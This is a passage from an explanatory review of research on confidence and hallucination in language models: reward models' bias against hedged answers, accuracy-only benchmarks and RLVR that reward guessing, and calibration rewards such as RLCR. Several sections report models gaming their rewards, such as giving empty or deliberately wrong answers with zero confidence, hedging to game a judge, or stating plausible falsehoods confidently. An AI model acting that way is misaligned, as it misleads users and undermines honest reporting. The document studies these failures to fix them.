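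In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. The raters therefore penalised expressions of doubt but did not reward extra certainty. This penalty is enough to favour confident models, since readers tend to take a plain answer as a confident one.

The effect is smaller than in the 60–40 example. If hedged texts win 91 times for every 100 wins by plain texts, the same calculation with λ = 0.1 shows training reducing a model's hedging rate from 50% to 28%. The texts also differed in other ways, so the hedges may not have caused all of the losses.

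*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) suggests one reason confident texts do well. The researchers gave several models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked errors in the texts, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

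A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertive wording made answers seem better or better answers seemed more assertive. But if raters overlook errors in assertive text, a reward model fitted to their choices will fail to penalise them.

The preference for confidence also varies between groups of raters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each difference affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant. They excluded questions with objectively correct answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered that chance by 14 percentage points. On Reddit, giving a definitive,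 unqualified answer raised it by 8 points. In PRISM, where people discussed contentious topics such as abortion and religion, asserting a definite opinion instead of staying neutral lowered it by 8 points.

### What reward models learn

Zhou and colleagues also tested the open reward model trained on their four datasets. They asked for the capitals of various countries and had the model score different openings to the reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than they actually did. But these scores are hard to interpret because the replies stopped at phrases like "I think it's", before giving an answer.

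The finished models showed a matching pattern. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the version after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used more hedges than strengtheners, while the version after RLHF used more strengtheners. Llama 2's chat models also shifted towards strengtheners compared with its base models.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on complete answers. They used the 2,985 answer pairs in RewardBench, where a good reward model should score the "chosen" answer above the "rejected" one. They added a prompt asking for confidence from 0 to 10, then appended random scores to the answers, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. They tested ArmoRM, a reward model, and Tulu 2 DPO, an assistant whose probabilities can serve as rewards.

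| Comparison | Result counted | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answers, no confidence scores | chosen answer wins | 92% | 75% |
| Same chosen answer, high and low confidence | high confidence wins | 97% | 60% |
| Same rejected answer, high and low confidence | high confidence wins | 87% | 59% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence, rejected answer with high | chosen answer wins | 40% | 64% |

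The third row shows the bias most clearly. ArmoRM gave the high-confidence version of a rejected answer the higher reward in 87% of cases, even though a low score would suit a rejected answer better. In the last row, the confidence scores were enough to reverse many of ArmoRM's rankings. Tulu 2 DPO had the same bias, but it was much weaker.

Newer reward models have the problem too. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They compared "The answer is …" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". In their view, a reward model competent at a task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last.

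The models generally scored wrong answers higher when they were not hedged. On MMLU, a Skywork model that led a major leaderboard scored the hedged version higher only 2.4% of the time. But a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored hedged wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one of the four question sets.

The models were also worse at recognising correct answers when those answers were hedged. The share they scored above a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by 27.1 points for the leading Skywork model. On grade-school mathematics, the Skywork model scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The smallest fall, 9.4 points, was in the older model that Zhou and colleagues had tested, but that model was often close to guessing even without hedging, so it had less accuracy to lose.

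### Repairing the reward

Leng and colleagues proposed two fixes that don't need an answer key. Both are variants of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF.

PPO-M changes the reward model. The researchers took ordinary preference data, added the request for a confidence score, and made a high-confidence and a low-confidence copy of every answer. They then fine-tuned an existing reward model with the loss

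$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_c,\text{high})-r(y_c,\text{low})\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(r(y_r,\text{low})-r(y_r,\text{high})\bigr),$$

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, y_c is the chosen answer and y_r is the rejected one. This teaches the model to reward high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. In one reward model, the share of rejected answers that scored better with high confidence fell from 93% to 38%. Its accuracy on the original pairs stayed at 82%.

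PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from an answer, scores the rest to get r̂, and compares this score with a running average r̄ of recent ones. The final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(s - 0.5),$$

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 3 receives 4.6 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 10%. For an answer that scores −1, the rewards are −2.6 and 0.6.

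Leng and colleagues applied both methods to SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They also ran ordinary PPO and a version of it that included requests for confidence but kept the biased reward model. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence, averaged over six test sets. The models either answered directly or reasoned step by step first.

| Training | Llama, direct | Llama, reasoning | Mistral, direct | Mistral, reasoning |
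|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

These averages don't support Leng and colleagues' conclusion that models were worse calibrated after ordinary PPO than after SFT. Calibration improved for Llama, partly because the model became more accurate, and hardly changed for Mistral. Ordinary PPO didn't prompt the models for confidence scores, so the reward model's bias towards high scores had little opportunity to affect training.

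When training included requests for a confidence score, Llama's ECE was about five points higher than with ordinary PPO. Its AUROC for direct answers was between 0.50 and 0.52 on every test set, which suggests it stated almost the same confidence each time. Mistral showed no such change, so the bias in the reward model doesn't always carry over to the assistant.

Both repairs reduced ECE in all four columns while roughly preserving the models' scores on two tests of general chat ability. But they did little to help the models' confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. Average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.60 with the repairs, compared with 0.54 to 0.58 for ordinary PPO. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence overall.

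The formula for PPO-C helps explain this. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so a model that expects an above-average score does best by stating 100%, and one that expects a below-average score does best by stating 0%. The formula never makes 70% the best choice, so it isn't a proper scoring rule. PPO-M has a similar weakness, because its training data only rank high confidence above low confidence or the reverse. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) instead checks whether each answer is correct and rewards the stated confidence with a proper scoring rule.

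Fein and colleagues corrected their reward models without retraining them. They recorded a model's internal activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and took the difference between the two averages as the "direction" of hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations before the model calculated its reward. The average loss of accuracy on hedged correct answers nearly disappeared, with results ranging from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 3.6 points. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test, stayed at 70.1%.

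The correction also weakened the preference for plain wording in cases where plain wording is better. When the four newer models could identify the correct answer, they scored its plain version above its hedged version 85% to 100% of the time before the correction, but only 56% to 77% of the time after it. A similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence had mixed results. At full strength, it raised the correlation, from 0.18 to 0.39, between the label one model favoured and whether that model had identified the correct answer. In the leading model, it cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13. Fein and colleagues did not train assistants with the corrected reward models, so the effect on an assistant's wording is unknown.

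### Do hedges deserve to lose?

Many hedges carry no information. If a model opens every answer with "I'm not sure, but", the phrase doesn't help readers decide which answers to check, and raters are right to prefer the same answers without it. Hedging can also be a way to avoid the question. The feature that lost 14 points in HH-RLHF combined uncertainty with deflection, and the instruction to write cautiously in Hosking and colleagues' experiment raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, reduces the reward by about 10% for each hedge beyond an allowance based on length, to discourage models from gaming the judge by hedging systematically.

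Even informative hedges may give raters a good reason to choose another answer. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine chat models to say how certain they were, answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time and hedged answers 32%. A rater who can't check the facts will often do better by choosing the more confident answer. This becomes a problem when a reward model learns the same rule, because an assistant can drop a hedge much more easily than it can correct a mistake.

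Pairwise comparison is also poorly suited to judging hedges. A hedge is informative if the model's hedged answers are right less often than its unhedged ones, but a rater sees only two answers at a time. A rater who doesn't know the correct answer can't distinguish a well-placed hedge from an empty one.

The objection applies in part to the tests of reward models, because the confidence signals in them were uninformative. Leng and colleagues assigned confidence scores at random, and Fein and colleagues put the same phrase in front of right and wrong answers. But if reward models penalised only needless doubt, they should penalise hedges much less on questions they can't answer. Fein and colleagues' models penalised hedges less on such questions in 19 of 20 combinations of model and question set, though often only slightly. In 18 of the 20, they still scored a correct answer higher without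 the hedge more than half the time on these questions. For the leading Skywork model, that share fell from 98.8% on questions it could answer to 87.2% on those it couldn't in one set of general-knowledge questions, but only from 99.7% to 98.6% on MMLU.

Developers increasingly use language models in place of human raters, and a judge given the correct answer can largely avoid choosing a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of answers to short factual questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and a mixture of Hindi and English, with reference answers supplied. The model chose a hedged correct answer over an assertive wrong one in 1,277 of 1,280 pairs. When both answers were correct, it chose the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and called the other four ties. An earlier pilot had suggested that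 the judge often marked hedged correct answers as wrong, but this effect disappeared after the researchers fixed unnatural wording, particularly in Hindi.

Because the judge so consistently chose plain answers over hedged ones of equal quality, a reward model fitted to those choices would learn to score plain answers much higher, even though the judge almost never put confidence ahead of correctness.

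Other judges tend to prefer hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which GPT-4V had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Training on those ratings would probably make a model hedge more.

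## Why does grading by accuracy teach a model to guess?

If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess may earn a point but "I don't know" never will. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint released in September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use this to explain why assistants still hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

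They first argue that base models make factual errors even if their training text contains none. They then ask why post-training fails to remove these errors, and put much of the blame on the tests developers use to compare models.

### Errors that begin in pretraining

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting new text, so a base model has to assign some probability to statements it has never seen, and some of those will be false. A model could avoid every error by answering "I don't know" to everything or by reciting its training text, but it would then predict new text poorly.

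To estimate how many, Kalai and colleagues compare generating statements with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the examples in this task are true statements from the training distribution, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. A classifier has to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the classifier: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and otherwise rejects it. The main theorem links the two tasks:

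$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here err is the share of statements the model generates that are false, err_iiv is the share of examples it misclassifies, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their real frequency. Cross-entropy training tends to keep this gap small.

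The factor of two comes from comparing the tasks one mistake at a time. Each falsehood makes up 1/(2|E|) of the Is-It-Valid examples. If the model accepts a falsehood, it also generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up a share q of real text, and therefore q/2 of the examples. A calibrated model gives the statements it rejects a total probability of about q. Nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods, because there are only |V| true statements and each rejected one gets at most 1/|E|.

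For example, if the training text never mentions someone's birthday, a classifier can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. It will misclassify about half of the examples, so by the theorem, the model's error rate on such statements is near 100%.

To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

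$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where sr is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. For birthdays, the second term is only 2/364. The third matters more. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% for a million examples and 18% for a hundred million.

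The theorem assumes that facts are arbitrary, so that knowing some of them is no help with the others. It doesn't cover facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain every hallucination. Books and articles are usually mentioned several times, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Other errors arise because a model is badly suited to a task. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked in ten trials how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, it answered "2" or "3", probably because it reads tokens instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out first and got it right.

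### Two senses of calibration

According to the theorem, a model that makes no errors on unlearnable facts must have a large δ. This is why Kalai and colleagues write that aligned models, meaning models that behave as their developers intend, "should be poorly calibrated". "Calibrated" here refers to how closely the text a model generates matches the distribution of its training text, not to the confidence it states in its answers, so this is not a recommendation of overconfidence.

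This sense of calibration comes from an earlier theorem in Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which defines calibration over the facts in generated text because the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Innovation* (2026) shows that if any facts are missing from the training text, a model calibrated in this way must give some probability to statements absent from that text.

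Suppose some people's birthdays are missing from the training text, and that in similar text, writers give the date 90% of the time and say they don't know it 10% of the time. Three models could respond as follows.

| Response to every such question | False replies | δ |
|---|---|---|
| A random date 90% of the time, "I don't know" 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0% | 0.9 |
| Always the same date for a given person | nearly 100% | nearly 1 |

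The first model reproduces the patterns in the text perfectly, and 90% of its replies are false. Kalai and colleagues use a model that treats unseen facts this way and memorises the rest to prove that, with enough training examples, a calibrated model's error rate need not be much higher than the singleton rate. The second model avoids false replies by departing from the text's patterns. The third departs from them even further and is nearly always wrong, so poor calibration in this sense is necessary for avoiding such errors but doesn't guarantee it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about this work, Vempala describes a harmful departure of this kind, in which post-training penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

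Stated confidence is separate from what δ measures. If the first model added "I am 1/365 certain" to every date it names, its stated confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its answers would be wrong just as often. A model that always abstains when it doesn't know, and states 90% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, would have a large δ and well-calibrated stated confidence.

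On multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, the two senses are nearly the same. The probability of the letter B is both the chance that the model will write B and its confidence that B is right. The diagrams for GPT-4 therefore apply to both senses, and the preprint reproduces them as evidence that base models are calibrated and that reinforcement learning can change this.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

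Hallucination isn't inevitable after pretraining. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could answer the questions they cover and respond "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues argue that models don't answer "I don't know" more often because most tests give them no credit for it.

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and zero for both errors and abstentions. A model that is unsure of the answer assigns each possible answer a probability of being right. At least one possible answer must be right, so these probabilities add up to at least one. If the number of possible answers is finite, at least one of them must therefore have a probability p above zero. Giving that answer has an expected score of p, while abstaining always scores zero, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns.

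Grading by accuracy rewards even wild guesses, because a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses nothing. Someone who guesses at 3,650 unknown birthdays can expect about ten points, while someone who admits ignorance gets none. The preprint compares this to students who bluff in written exams. It also describes two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is uncertain and another that always guesses. The one that always guesses ranks higher on an accuracy leaderboard.

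### Putting a price on errors

The result changes if a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with a probability p of being right now has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L,$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of 3 raises the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The preprint mistakenly gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold.) A test can create the same incentives as a penalty of L by giving t = L/(1 + L) points for an abstention and nothing for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts these scores to the penalty scheme. Kalai and colleagues trace the use of such penalties to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

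Model C from the first section shows the effect. It gets 540 of 600 questions right at 90% confidence and 160 of 400 right at 40% confidence. It can either answer all 1,000 questions or abstain on the 400 at 40% confidence.

| Penalty for an error | Answer only above | Score, answering all 1,000 | Score, abstaining on 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.20 | 0.36 |
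| 9 | 90% | −2.00 | 0.00 |

Under plain accuracy, abstaining when unsure lowers C's score by 16 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, answering everything gives 700 right answers minus 300 wrong ones, or 0.40 per question, while abstaining when unsure gives 540 minus 60, or 0.48. With a penalty of 9, even C's more confident answers average zero points, because its higher confidence level equals the break-even threshold.

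Penalties also separate C from models A and B, which are as accurate as C but state 100% and 70% confidence, respectively, on every question. Suppose the penalty is 3 and each model uses its stated confidence to decide whether to answer. A answers every question and scores −0.20, B abstains on every question and scores zero, and C scores 0.36. The Brier score ranks the models in the same order, and the two scores are closely related. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging this kind of threshold score over all thresholds gives a reward made up of correctness and the Brier score.

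### The same incentive during training

*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's blog post about the preprint, accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The proposed explanation is that developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their test scores, so they tend to keep whatever raises accuracy.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the model directly on the accuracy grade. In the earlier example of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where two of eight solutions were correct, each wrong one scored about −0.6. A reply of "I don't know" would also earn no reward and score about −0.6, so training would make it less likely, just as it would a wrong answer.

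If all eight replies earn no reward, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The pressure to guess therefore comes from questions that the model sometimes gets right, if only by luck. If it guesses an unknown birthday eight times, one guess will be right in about 2% of such groups. That guess then scores +2.6, and the other seven replies each score −0.4. Over many such questions, training favours naming a date over replying "I don't know".

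The obvious remedy is to penalise wrong answers in the reward. *EchoSpec* (2026), a method for training search agents, treats ordinary exact-match training as the special case with no penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a common version gives a positive reward for a right answer, nothing for an abstention and a fixed penalty for an error. A model that maximises this reward follows the threshold rule, but only for the penalty used in training. If developers train it with a penalty of 1, the reward doesn't teach it to be more careful for a user who needs 90% certainty.

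Standard GRPO can also remove the effect of the penalty's size. If L is the penalty for a wrong answer, a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers has an average reward of −0.75L and a standard deviation of about 0.43L. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels L, so each abstention scores +1.7 and each error −0.6 whether the penalty is 0.1 or 9. With a penalty of 0.1, a model should abstain only when its answer has less than about a 9% chance of being right. But in *EchoSpec*'s experiments, models trained with that penalty abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 training steps. Leaving out the division restored control over how often they abstained.

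*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses collapses of this kind and presents them as a caveat to the proposal to penalise errors. Even when the desired behaviour would earn the highest reward, training can produce different behaviour.

The theory proves what a model that maximises its score would do, but it doesn't measure how much of the hallucination in real assistants comes from the incentive to guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, but don't separate the two empirically. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that language models have no internal mechanism for withholding an answer. This objection depends on whether they can detect their own ignorance.

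### What benchmarks reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What counts as success | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | right option chosen | none |
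| BIG-Bench Hard | right option or exact match | none |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | answer equivalent to the correct one | none |
| IFEval | instructions followed | none |
| SWE-bench | software patch passes tests | none |
| Humanity's Last Exam | right option or equivalent answer | none |
| WildBench | language model's rating from 1 to 10 | partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses real user chats and may still score a bluff above an admission of ignorance. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations.

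Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the wider HELM collection includes tests where "I don't know" can be the right answer. Their claim is about the few most prominent scores. Humanity's Last Exam also reports a calibration error, but they don't consider this a substitute for penalising mistakes. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence would have a calibration error of zero, and users who ignore low-confidence warnings would still read its false answers.

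Accuracy can hide a large difference in reliability, as two OpenAI models show. Kalai and colleagues ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no instruction about scoring and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
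| GPT-5-mini, told to answer | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to answer | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes more than three times as many errors. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5-mini would score −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56. OpenAI had published a similar comparison, in which one model had 22% accuracy and a 26% error rate, and the other had 24% accuracy and a 75% error rate.

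The last two rows suggest that GPT-5-mini mostly abstained on questions it would have gotten wrong. When it was told to answer, the share of questions it attempted rose by about 62 percentage points, but its accuracy rose by only about 6. Roughly one in ten of the extra answers was right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction.

The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't establish that accuracy scores made o4-mini guess. It does show that a developer can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released the newer model even though it scored lower on this measure.

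### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the main benchmarks instead of adding more specialised tests of hallucination, because the main scores would still outweigh those tests. They propose "open rubrics", in which each question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. To measure ordinary accuracy, the question would instead include an instruction to make a best guess. Some human exams have used stated penalties for wrong answers, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

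If the penalty for a wrong answer is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious to be, and no single policy is best for every penalty. If the rubric states the penalty, one model can do well under every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

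In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple safeguard on four leading models to see which tests would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then checked whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the model kept its first answer. Otherwise, it abstained. The table gives average scores without and with this check.

| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
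|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the error rate. The check cut GPT-5's errors from 44% to 14% and Gemini's from 28% to 9%. But it also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Claude Opus 4.5 changed least, partly because it already declined to answer about a third of the questions.

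A penalty reverses this incentive even if the question doesn't mention it. In the second column, the check raises every score. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule also raised all four scores, even without the check. Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The third column is weaker evidence than it looks. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so in that condition the researchers had each model pick the better of its two answers. The small gains there come from a second attempt, not from admitting uncertainty. The experiment also involved no training and can't show whether developers would adopt the check if benchmarks changed.

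### Do models follow the stated rule?

The four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

Smaller models may not respond to the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of openly available models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters and from different stages of post-training, on 500 short factual questions using the wording from Kalai and colleagues. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them more cautious, but their average abstention rate fell from 24% to 19%.

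Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, this raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The threshold still made almost no difference, as the models abstained 93% of the time at a threshold of 50% and 92% of the time at 90%. They were mostly responding to the format rather than following the rule, which someone who saw only the high abstention rate could miss.

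The models' lack of information about their own answers doesn't fully explain this. Moon also asked each model whether its answer was right, converted the response into a calibrated probability, and applied the threshold outside the model. This procedure produced answers to 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The conversion relied on known answers to the same set of questions, and the procedure worked much less well when the conversion came from easier questions. In another test, Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, and the threshold still had little effect on whether they gave it.

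Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also responded little to the threshold when Moon used the "I abstain" line. None of them was a leading commercial model, so the results don't contradict those of Kalai and colleagues. Wording matters for larger models too. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma 3 27B at most thresholds. When the threshold was 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time. A benchmark with open rubrics may therefore partly measure how well a model responds to one phrasing.

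In ordinary conversation, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, people rarely say how sure an answer has to be, so even a model that follows stated rules perfectly would have to infer the stakes from the question. Inventing the meaning of an acronym, for example, is usually less harmful than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. Grading answers only as right, wrong or abstaining also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess", which are often more useful than no answer. Better tests would not settle whether customers want an assistant that often declines to answer.

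## Can a model be rewarded for stating its confidence accurately?

Developers can design a reward that a model maximises by giving its best answer and stating its true chance of being right. Researchers have trained models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on such rewards, and the models' stated confidence usually became much better calibrated. Researchers disagree about whether the training also makes models less accurate.

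### A reward for accuracy and honesty

The best-known method is RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its doubts and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. A checker set y to 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The reward was

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

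The total reward is the usual RLVR reward minus the Brier score. At full confidence, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 1. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one loses 0.25. At zero confidence, both score 0.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 \;=\; p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating the true probability. With p = 0.6, a model that states 60% averages 0.36, and one that states 100% averages only 0.20. The model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right, because p² rises with p and a deliberately wrong answer can't score above zero.

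The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. Stated confidence affects the reward only through the Brier term, but with that term alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

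### When a scoring rule rewards wrong answers

Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. With a logarithmic score, a right answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model honestly says so, its expected reward is 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns ln 1, which is zero, so the model does better by not trying. An honest attempt has a positive expected reward only if its chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger bonus for correctness lowers this threshold, but no finite bonus brings it to zero, because the logarithmic penalty is unbounded.

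Doubling the weight of the Brier term causes the same problem. The expected reward for an honest answer becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%.

Damani and colleagues first demonstrated the failure in an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities, then could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer. When trained with the logarithmic score, it nearly always gave the invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with RLCR, it got 34% of its predictions right, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On real questions, the model trained with the logarithmic score did not fail in this way, but was slightly less accurate than the one trained with RLCR.

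Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) did find the failure on real questions in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages, with some of the passages removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
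|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two faulty rewards did the most damage, in relative terms, on hard questions, where an honest attempt is least likely to be rewarded. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, both pushed accuracy to almost zero. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. Reducing the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 avoided the problem, because a deliberate error then has a higher expected reward than the model's best answer only when that answer has roughly a 1% chance or less of being right.

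Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards never favour a deliberate error. All of them can be built by taking the penalty scores that Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, averaging them across different confidence thresholds, and optionally adding a fixed bonus for right answers.

### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and for two-thirds of the questions the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. They trained a second copy of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

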